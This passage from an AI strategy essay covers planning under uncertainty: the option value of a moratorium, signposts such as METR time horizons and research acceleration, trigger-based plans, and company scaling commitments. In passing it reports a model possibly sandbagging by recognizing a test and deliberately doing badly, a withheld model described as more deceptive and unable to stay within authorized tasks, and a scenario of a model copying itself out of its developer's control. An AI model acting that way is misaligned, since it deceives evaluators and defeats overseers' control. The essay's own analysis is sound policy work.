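|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Takeoff speed | 53.75 | 53.75 | 52.5 |
| Lead | 57.5 | 55 | 47.5 |
| Offense–defense balance | 56.25 | 50.625 | 56.25 |
| All three | 66.25 | 59.375 | 57.5 |

A planner who must choose today loses nothing if the moratorium is no longer available, because cooperative development is the best choice anyway. The loss is larger if the planner will learn the offense–defense balance before choosing. When offense has the advantage, the moratorium would have scored 47.5, while the best remaining strategy, the hedge, scores 36.25. That loss of 11.25 points happens half the time, so the expected loss is 5.625 points. The expected loss is 2.5 points if the planner will learn the lead instead, and zero if the planner will learn takeoff speed.

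Making a moratorium harder does harm if later evidence would have made it the best choice. Founders can easily miss this because, when they decide, a moratorium may look like a strategy that nobody would choose.

One company is unlikely to eliminate the option of a moratorium by itself. If founding it lowers the chance that a moratorium will be available by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is about 0.56 points for someone who will learn the offense–defense balance. A company that improved the world's prospects by a full point in other ways would still be worth founding. The founders need to estimate both the loss and the benefit, and they have an obvious reason to be optimistic about both.

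### Not founding can close options too

Supporters of founding can use the same argument for their side, because a place at the frontier may be impossible to gain later. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first major funding round in 2021. By 2026 it had raised more than a thousand times as much. A group that waited until 2026 to be sure the world needed another careful company would have to compete with businesses that had already reserved many of the chips.

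The last column of the table gives one version of this worry. Suppose that if careful people stayed out, no government could trust any of the leading developers with a national project, so strategic advantage would be unavailable. A planner who will learn the lead would then lose 10 points, four times the loss if the moratorium were unavailable, while one who will learn the offense–defense balance would lose nothing. Which option is more worth protecting therefore depends on which unknown the planner expects to resolve.

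Founding a company with the option of closing it later is less flexible than it might seem, because closing it does not restore the earlier situation. The staff would keep their knowledge, competitors would keep the speed they had gained, and another company might buy the chips. The option to close is worth most in the first year or two, before the company has much influence, and least once the company is important enough for its departure to matter.

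The argument for founding a careful AI company also weakens as more of them exist. The first may set standards that nobody else would have, but a fifth would add less while still competing for researchers and chips. Anthropic's reasoning from 2021 is therefore not enough on its own to justify founding a new company in 2026.

### Questions to answer before founding or funding one

A new company first needs to settle who can order a halt and what a halt would cost them. Each Anthropic co-founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. If a halt cut the share price in half, each would lose about $10 billion on paper, or $2 billion counting only the part they plan to keep. The trustees would lose nothing, but they cannot order a halt. A new company could give people who own no shares written authority to order one, and have them use it in exercises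 before a real emergency.

Founders should also estimate how long the company could survive without releasing a better model. This depends on its cash, which computing contracts it can cancel or resell, and how quickly its customers would leave. If it could survive only three months, a promise to pause for a year is not credible. Founders should redo the estimate before signing any large contract, since a single contract can change it.

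Staff might also refuse to accept a halt. A board with no plan for this may face a revolt like the one OpenAI's board faced over four days. Employees would have less reason to revolt if they had agreed to the conditions for a halt when they joined, or if part of their pay did not depend on the share price.

Founders should decide who outside the company can enforce its promises. A state attorney general could require OpenAI to stay under nonprofit control, whereas a company that writes its own safety policy can usually rewrite it. A contract that gives an outside body the right to sue, or that commits investors in advance to accepting a pause, would be harder to abandon than such a policy.

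Funders have the most influence before the company has other sources of money, so they should attach conditions to the first investment. They should also consider what else the money could fund. An organization that tests models or develops ways to verify a treaty might have less influence than a frontier company, but if it turns out to be a mistake, its funders can close it without leaving another competitor's technology behind.

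## Choosing and reading signposts

Founders, funders and governments that have kept their options open still need to know when to use them. They can watch for *signposts*, observable facts that shift belief about which world we are in. The town on the river used one when it voted to raise its wall if the water passed a certain mark. For AI, by late 2026 there are several measurements bearing on takeoff speed, a few on the lead, and scattered evidence about the offense–defense balance, though none is as simple as a mark on a river.

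### What makes a good signpost

A good signpost looks clearly different in each scenario. The number of people using AI is easy to count, but it would grow quickly in either a fast or a slow takeoff, so it is nearly useless for telling them apart. A better signpost is how quickly a company improves its models once AI does much of the research, which should differ a great deal between the two.

A signpost also has to appear early enough to act on. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals across a continent would be strong evidence that offense has the advantage, but by then thousands of people might have downloaded the model used in the attack. The clearest signposts often appear late, so planners usually have to rely on weaker evidence that arrives sooner.

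A signpost should be hard to fake. Companies choose which test scores to publish and can train their models for particular tests. A model might also recognize a test and deliberately do badly, a possibility that Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers in its section on biological and other weapons. Chip purchases and electricity use are harder to disguise than test scores.

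Finally, a signpost must be visible to the people who must decide. A company's researchers may know how much AI speeds up their work, but a legislature cannot act on that number if it stays inside the company.

Few signposts do well on all four criteria. Research speed inside the leading companies is an early and informative signpost but is mostly hidden from outsiders, and public benchmarks are less closely connected to takeoff speed.

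### The likelihood ratio

How far a signpost should shift someone's beliefs depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the reading in one world divided by the probability of seeing it in the other. To update, a planner multiplies the odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(reading | fast takeoff) / P(reading | slow takeoff)

Suppose two planners both think there is a 60 percent chance of seeing AI progress double in speed at some company by a certain date if takeoff will be fast, and a 20 percent chance if it will be slow. The doubling is then three times as likely under a fast takeoff. If it happens, a planner who started at even odds should now put the chance of a fast takeoff at 75 percent, and one who started at 20 percent should move to 43 percent. In the eight-world example, the first planner would switch from cooperative development to strategic advantage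 and the second would not, although they agree about the evidence.

If the date passes without a doubling, the ratio is 40 percent divided by 80 percent, or one-half, and the first planner should lower their estimate from 50 to 33 percent.

Planners can easily count the same evidence several times. Three independent readings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would take a planner from 50 to 96 percent. If all three depend on the same coding tests, the second and third add very little, and the planner should end up not far above 75 percent. Most of the 2026 evidence on takeoff speed overlaps in this way.

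### Takeoff speed

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

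A rising growth rate is better evidence of a fast takeoff than rapid growth at a constant rate, which a gradual takeoff could also produce for years. METR (2026) found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and the pace has nearly doubled since.

The trend in METR's AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

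Time horizons measure what models can do, and only indirectly how fast research is going. METR also studied research speed itself. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. On the company's own capability index, progress since October 2025 had run at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

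When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have pulled ahead of the others, but METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks.

A small experiment makes the speed-up at least plausible. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of human work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But this was a pilot with only one task, of the kind AI is best at.

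Google, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own AI research in its October report, although AI was automating some parts. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

Then, in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements can be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could do a large share of the work while the overall pace stays the same. Things may also have changed since October,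 or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and this one gives no rate of progress.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. In September, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high and ahead of the earlier trend, but one model is not much evidence that the trend has changed.

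Part of the apparent disagreement comes from the scales. The Epoch index has risen roughly linearly while time horizons have grown exponentially, but both could reflect the same progress if each additional index point multiplies the time horizon by a constant factor. A point on the index has no natural size, so a linear rise does not show that progress is steady in any sense that matters for takeoff.

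The rest comes mostly from the type of work. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Results are worse where success is hard to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index.

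OpenAI's internal figures are similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models. Naam (2026) thinks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data should replace benchmarks as the basis for forecasts. Naam calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

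This is a serious objection to extrapolating METR's chart, though perhaps less serious than the ratios suggest. Naam acknowledges that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone and that Anthropic may be far ahead. More importantly, a system can speed up the people who use it without reliably finishing whole tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" the company's research, but that overall progress will probably grow more slowly than measures such as the number of experiments.

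Even a confirmed doubling at Anthropic would not settle the main question about takeoff. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. An intelligence explosion requires that better AI supply more research labor, that the extra labor increase total research effort even with a fixed stock of chips, and that the extra effort produce better AI.

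Davidson considers the recent speed-up good evidence for the first link. On the second, it shows that a large speed-up is possible despite a shortage of chips for experiments, but the shortage could still stop progress from accelerating later. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about roughly this point. A better signpost for this purpose would be the speed of progress at a company whose AI labor had grown much faster than its supply of chips.

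### Lead

The public gap between the top companies is small and changes abruptly with each release. In early November, Fable 5.2 led the Epoch index by five points, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year. By November 17, Epoch had tested OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra and found that it roughly tied Fable 5.2. The measured lead had almost disappeared in about a week, although OpenAI had presumably been working on its model for much longer.

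Google had made a similar jump in September. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the new model 53 points on a different index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous best in the comparison was 41, and the company had not released a model above its cheaper "Flash" class for more than seven months. Anyone measuring the lead the day before would have put Google well behind. Only selected users could try Argon at launch, so a comparison of publicly available models would still have left it out.

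The gap between countries seems larger, at up to nine months in Ahmed's report, the highest of the recent estimates. Nine months is also a reasonable working figure for open-weight models. The best of them are Chinese, so they must trail the best closed American model by at least as much as the best Chinese model does, and possibly somewhat more, because China also has closed models.

A planner therefore has to measure the gap that matters for the decision. An American president considering a national project needs to know the gap with China, which may be large. An American company deciding whether it can pause alone without falling behind needs to know the gap with its closest competitor, which may be only weeks.

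*Unreleased models* can hide a lead, as Claude did in 2022, or make one appear where there is none. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed that an unreleased model had reached 0.732 on a key measure of its initial training, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). Companies usually reveal less than this, but nobody can convert the score into a lead in months without knowing how rivals' unreleased models score. If one company tests its models internally for four months and another releases them after one, the first is three months further ahead than it appears from public scores.

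*Distillation*, or training on a stronger model's answers, makes followers look stronger than they are. A developer that uses it can come close to the stronger model's scores without being able to make the next advance alone. A Chinese developer that relies on distillation could therefore be much more than nine months away from taking the lead by itself.

*Chip supply* affects how much a country can do with a model. A benchmark usually tests one system at a time, but a company automating its research might want to run a hundred thousand copies. Two countries with equally good models could therefore differ greatly in how much AI labor they have. Chip supply is also an early signpost, since chips delivered this year determine what developers can train next year. Rapid growth in China's own chip production would be a warning that the lead will shrink, even if the gap in test scores stays the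 same.

Faster progress can also distort a lead measured in months. If both sides double their pace, the rival can cover the same gap in half the time, so the lead in months halves even though the gap itself has not changed.

### Offense–defense balance

Since the offense–defense balance can differ between domains, each domain needs its own signposts. A planner should not average signposts across domains, because good defenses against hackers would not make up for an easy way to start a pandemic.

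In *cybersecurity*, the best recent case concerns PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) lists the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among those that temporarily limited access to their sites.

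By October 26, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Defenders had found the flaws before attackers did and had got through the most dangerous days.

Five days without reported mass exploitation is mildly encouraging. Suppose a planner thinks this had an 80 percent chance of happening if defense has the advantage and a 50 percent chance if offense does. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, which moves someone from even odds to about 62 percent in favor of defense. The ratio is not higher because careful intruders avoid notice, and because this emergency was unusually well publicized, whereas owners of small websites may never hear about the next one.

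A worrying trend can be weak evidence about AI. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between the release of a fix for a software flaw and the first attack on that flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Most of that drop happened before AI could do much hacking, so a further drop might be caused by AI or might just continue the old trend.

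Defenders also have to fix the flaws AI finds. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. Newer models find far more, as Anthropic's Mythos did in the spring. A useful signpost would be the share of serious AI-found flaws that users have patched within, say, two weeks. If discoveries keep outpacing repairs, every flaw that becomes public gives attackers one more to exploit.

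There is much less evidence about *biology*, and its implications are less clear. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. This result reflects the limits of the tests as much as the abilities of the models.

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Novices with AI were no more likely to finish the core series of tasks (5.2 percent) than those with only the internet (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. The trial tested models that are now well over a year old. It also did not measure how much AI helps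 trained biologists, who might be more dangerous, or how much it would speed up work on vaccines. Planners therefore have little reason to move far from their initial odds on biology.

### The readings side by side

In this table, "weak" means a likelihood ratio below 2 and "moderate" means one between 2 and 5. The ratings are judgments, and no reading seems to deserve a ratio above 5.

| Signpost | Latest reading | What it favors | How strongly |
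|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizons | Doubling every 3.6 months, up to 27 hours | Fast takeoff | Weak, since it covers checkable tasks |
| Research speed at Anthropic | About twice the earlier rate | Fast takeoff | Moderate |
| Research speed at Google | No significant speed-up in October | Slow takeoff | Weak after Kavukcuoglu's remark |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174, above a trend of 14 points a year | Fast takeoff | Weak, and overlaps with the first two |
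| AI on real office and research work | Below employee standard at Epoch, 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI | Slow takeoff | Weak |
| Gap between top companies | Roughly level in mid-November | Small lead | Moderate for public models |
| Gap between the US and China | Up to nine months | Large lead | Weak until someone separates out distillation |
| PHP flaws | No mass exploitation reported after five days | Defense, in cybersecurity | Weak |
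| Time from fix to attack | 63 days down to five by 2023 | Offense, in cybersecurity | Weak, because the trend predates capable AI |
| Novices in the laboratory | No significant benefit from mid-2025 models | Defense, in biology | Very weak by now |

Together, the readings justify giving a fast takeoff more weight than a year ago, but not treating it as settled. They justify a much smaller change in beliefs about the offense–defense balance.

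### How signposts mislead

The strongest evidence on takeoff speed is secret. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, but the redaction leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgment, so they should discount the result somewhat. In the earlier example, the doubling had a likelihood ratio of 3. If there is a 20 percent chance that the hidden evidence was misleading, and METR would then have been equally likely to report a doubling in either world, the ratio falls to about 2.2.

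Secrecy also lets a company choose its wording. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the private version of the same document, called it plausible that it had passed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

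Comparing only public models can also hide a change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at those models could believe that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise normal. Anthropic's unreleased models make that much harder to believe.

Benchmarks also *saturate*. Once the best models get nearly everything right, evaluators can't use the test to tell a small improvement from a huge one, and the leader's advantage seems to disappear. Harder tests take a long time to calibrate. Timing two experts on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. If AI keeps improving at the current rate, evaluators could lose the ability to measure its progress when the measurements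 matter most.

Other warnings arrive too late. METR began work at Anthropic on August 12 and published on November 5. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grew by about 70 percent between those dates. That delay is tolerable if a government needs a few weeks to respond, but not if it needs a new law. For irreversible decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, the signpost has to come from tests done beforehand.

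The most stubborn problem is that people interpret signposts to support the strategy they already favor. A supporter of racing can treat a small lead as a reason to hurry and a large one as proof that the race is winnable. A supporter of a moratorium can treat a fast takeoff as an emergency and a slow one as a chance to negotiate. Each of these arguments may be sound, but someone who would favor the same strategy whichever way the signpost reads is not using it to choose a strategy.

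Even careful readers can reach opposite conclusions. Writing within two weeks of each other in November, Mowshowitz thought a simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, while Naam thought such forecasts no longer reflected real work. Mowshowitz gave more weight to Anthropic's acceleration and Naam to the task data from OpenAI and Google, so each emphasized the companies whose figures supported their argument.

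The best protection against misreading a signpost is to write down the expected readings, and how likely each would be in each world, before the results come in. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The finding is more credible because they did not expect it.

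## Tying signposts to decisions in advance

A planner who writes down the expected readings beforehand can also write down what to do about each one. A *trigger* is a signpost reading that calls for an action agreed in advance. Without triggers, planners have to argue about strategy again after every new reading.

### Planning from assumptions

RAND developed a method for tying signposts to decisions for the US Army as the Cold War ended and the army could no longer plan for one likely future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts from an existing plan instead of a forecast. Planners list the assumptions behind the plan and pick out the ones that could fail within the planning period and would force major changes. For each of these they choose signposts, "shaping actions" that make the assumption more likely to hold, and "hedging actions" that prepare for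 its failure. Dewar's later book of the same name illustrates the difference between the two kinds of action with a dinner date. Taking an unreliable car to a mechanic is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow the neighbor's car is a hedging action.

Planners often overlook their most important assumptions. In late 2000, Dewar pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume the boom would continue, which surprised its head of planning. The market turned down before the company had fully considered that the boom might end. AI strategies have such assumptions too. Cooperative development, for example, assumes that regulators can keep up with AI progress and that developers gain little by breaking the rules.

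Some actions cannot wait for a trigger. Dewar and colleagues ask whether there will be a warning before an assumption fails, and whether it will leave enough time to act. If both are true, the planner can wait. If there will be no warning, the planner can wait only if the action would still work after the failure. Thieves would probably give no warning before stealing a model's weights, and nobody could get the weights back, so companies have to protect them in advance. If the law already allows it, an order to stop a training run takes only days, so it can wait for a trigger.

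The oil company Shell used signposts in this way when it was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. The project depended on high gas prices, which could collapse if Western Europe dropped its informal 35 percent limit on Soviet oil and gas. Shell's planners worked out what a Soviet opening to the West would look like and who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist he brought to Moscow in 1985. Meanwhile, Shell worked to cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. This account comes from a book by one of Shell's former planners, so it may overstate how well the method worked.

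### When each path runs out

Dewar's method identifies what to watch but helps less with timing. Marjolijn Haasnoot of the Dutch research institute Deltares and her colleagues developed "adaptive pathways" to help with this. Planners work out under what conditions each measure will stop working and which other measures they could still switch to then. The result looks like a subway map, on which some lines connect and others end. Planners set each trigger early enough to finish the next measure before the current one fails. That can be very early, since the Dutch took about half a century to complete the flood defenses they began after the 1953 flood, according to ClimateChangePost.

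London's plan for the Thames Estuary shows how construction time affects the deadline for a decision. The same flood led Britain to build the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, which began operating 29 years later, in 1982. The Environment Agency expects the barrier to provide its current level of protection until about 2070. If replacing or upgrading it also takes about 30 years, the government must choose an option by 2040, which is the deadline in the plan. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defenses, and changes the dates if necessary. In 2023 it moved the date for raising defenses upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. Meanwhile, planners reserve land for future defenses so that houses aren't built on it.

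The same calculation works for AI, except that the signposts move much faster. If a measurement doubles at a steady rate, then

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^((months to measure + months to act) / doubling time)

Suppose a government decides that AI able to complete month-long tasks (about 160 working hours) needs strict controls. If evaluators need three months to measure METR's time horizons and officials need six months to impose the controls, time horizons will double two and a half times in those nine months at the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. The trigger should therefore be about 28 hours, and the best public models already reach up to 27. If the controls take 18 months, as most of the SAFE AI Act would, the trigger should be less than three hours, which AI passed long ago.

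Cutting the response time by 3.6 months lets the government wait until the level is twice as high before acting. With AI, preparing the action may therefore be more useful than arguing about the exact threshold.

### What companies promised

AI companies have made the most use of triggers so far, through *if-then commitments*. Such a commitment names a dangerous capability and the safeguards a company must have in place if its models reach it. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

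Some of this worked. In assessing its own policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy made it develop better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons. The company switched on these stricter safeguards in May 2025.

But the thresholds were more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time the studies ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

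The early policy also included a promise to pause training if safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case. The third version took effect on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls it the most significant update yet.

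Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the general promise with narrower ones. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It promises to delay highly capable models in two situations:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.
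- If all the competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, and delay until it can.

Anthropic no longer promises to delay at all in a close race against careless competitors, the situation many people fear most. The company argues that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. This fits the racing models of Tan and of Abraham and colleagues.

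Critics objected more to the broken expectation than to this reasoning. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company "to a mast". Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders now expect the company's safety efforts to interfere little with its business plans. A limited promise that a company keeps is more useful to planners than a broad one it abandons, but other companies' promises are now less credible too.

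In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks pausing is appropriate. In November, Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Neither statement is a trigger, because neither specifies the evidence that would lead the company to act.

### Two tests in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the version in force since July, the company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal pace, and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

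Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the wording of three versions of Anthropic's filing to sell shares. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, although it had not observed the required acceleration from its current models.

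It is sensible to count expectations for the same reason that London will choose its next barrier long before the old one fails. But outsiders cannot check the decision, because METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic redacted. The observed evidence was also very close to the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by mid-July, although METR considered it plausible that it had.

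Meeting the threshold did not require a pause. At this stage, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or AI, pursue ambitious security research, and test its models' alignment more systematically. It also aims to be better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards than the outsiders in its bug-hunting program. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reached this last goal for its biological weapons safeguards on October 6, almost three months ahead of schedule.

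Then, on November 30, Anthropic did more than its policy required by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This was a real sacrifice for a company with such large expenses. But pausing releases does not by itself slow the company's internal research, which is what the threshold measures. Amodei still calls halting development infeasible and undesirable, and prefers legal limits on how fast it proceeds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a plan to publish more detailed proposals on the pace of research.

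OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

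Here the action fitted the evidence, because the tests found a fault in one model and OpenAI withheld that model. It also acted before the release, when it could still prevent the harm. But the delay was short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. The case therefore shows that OpenAI will give up a release, which is much easier than giving up its competitive position.

### When prevention fails

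Company policies mostly describe how to prevent a disaster. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, asks what happens if prevention fails and several organizations have to respond at once. In one of the paper's scenarios, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further. Organizations could respond in ways that are reasonable individually but undermine each other. The developer might want to shut down its service, a cloud provider might wait for a court order, and a security agency might prefer to watch the model in secret.

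Mengesha argues that organizations spend too little preparing for this because the benefits are shared while each pays its own costs. Companies also like to keep their intentions vague, which helps them bargain with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes matters worse. In experiments modeled on climate change, groups of players can avoid a catastrophe by contributing enough money between them, but when they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it to succeed.

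Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for each one. Each plan would specify the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between plans and organize regular exercises. Organizations with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and those that failed to act on their own triggers could forfeit a deposit.

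Other fields have parts of such a system. International health rules require countries to report serious outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share a standard scale for the severity of accidents. But those systems took decades to develop, and AI incidents are harder to classify. Mengesha accepts that organizations might file impressive plans they cannot carry out, and that officials might mistake a full registry for real preparation. Rival governments are also unlikely to reveal their plans to each other. The paper therefore suggests starting within one country or between close allies, though such a registry would help more with an accident than with a race.

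Exercises can show whether a plan works under pressure. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 two-hour simulations, each using one of nine crises involving human-level AI. Policymakers, researchers and people from industry spent a total of more than 1,400 hours playing them, which implies about 13 players per session. In one scenario, played six times, China announces a $200 billion program to build human-level AI within a year. An American company then claims it has already succeeded and asks Washington for help.

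Even experienced policymakers struggled. From the discussions, the organizers saw a need for credible ways to check technical claims, established ways for the government to work with leading AI companies, faster analysis of threats, and the ability to act at short notice. Six sessions without a comparison group cannot show which preparations would help most. Still, a government could prepare to check technical claims by deciding in advance who would test a leading AI company's model and how soon they must report.

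### A sample plan

The plan below is for an American government that has adopted the hedge from the eight-world example. The thresholds and times are invented, and Congress would first have to grant several of the powers it requires.

| Signpost | Trigger | Action | Who acts | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed, with a small lead | AI progress at two companies runs at three times its earlier pace, and China is less than 3 months behind | Freeze the largest training runs for 90 days and offer China a draft treaty (toward a moratorium) | President and commerce secretary | 1 for the freeze, 12 or more for a treaty |
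| Research speed, with a large lead | The same pace, and China is more than 12 months behind in two assessments in a row | Move the leading projects into secure facilities under government control (toward strategic advantage) | President and Congress | 6, if the facilities are ready |
| Software repairs, with steady research speed | For a year, users fix 80 percent of serious AI-found flaws within two weeks, and AI progress stays below twice its earlier pace | Open advanced models to more developers under shared testing rules (toward cooperative development) | CAISI and allied institutes | 6 |
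| Laboratory trials in biology | Novices using a new model succeed at least twice as often as those without it | Block the release of its weights and restrict its answers on biology | The company, or CAISI if it refuses | Less than 1 |
| Chip register | Inspectors cannot find 5 percent of registered AI chips | Make surprise inspections and stop sales to the buyers responsible | Commerce Department | 2 |

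The first two rows list opposite responses to the same research speed because, in the worked example, the best strategy for a fast takeoff depends on the lead. Dewar and colleagues recommend examining failed assumptions one at a time, because ten assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations. With AI, examining takeoff speed and the lead separately would hide the most important choice in the plan. If China is between 3 and 12 months behind, the government keeps the hedge.

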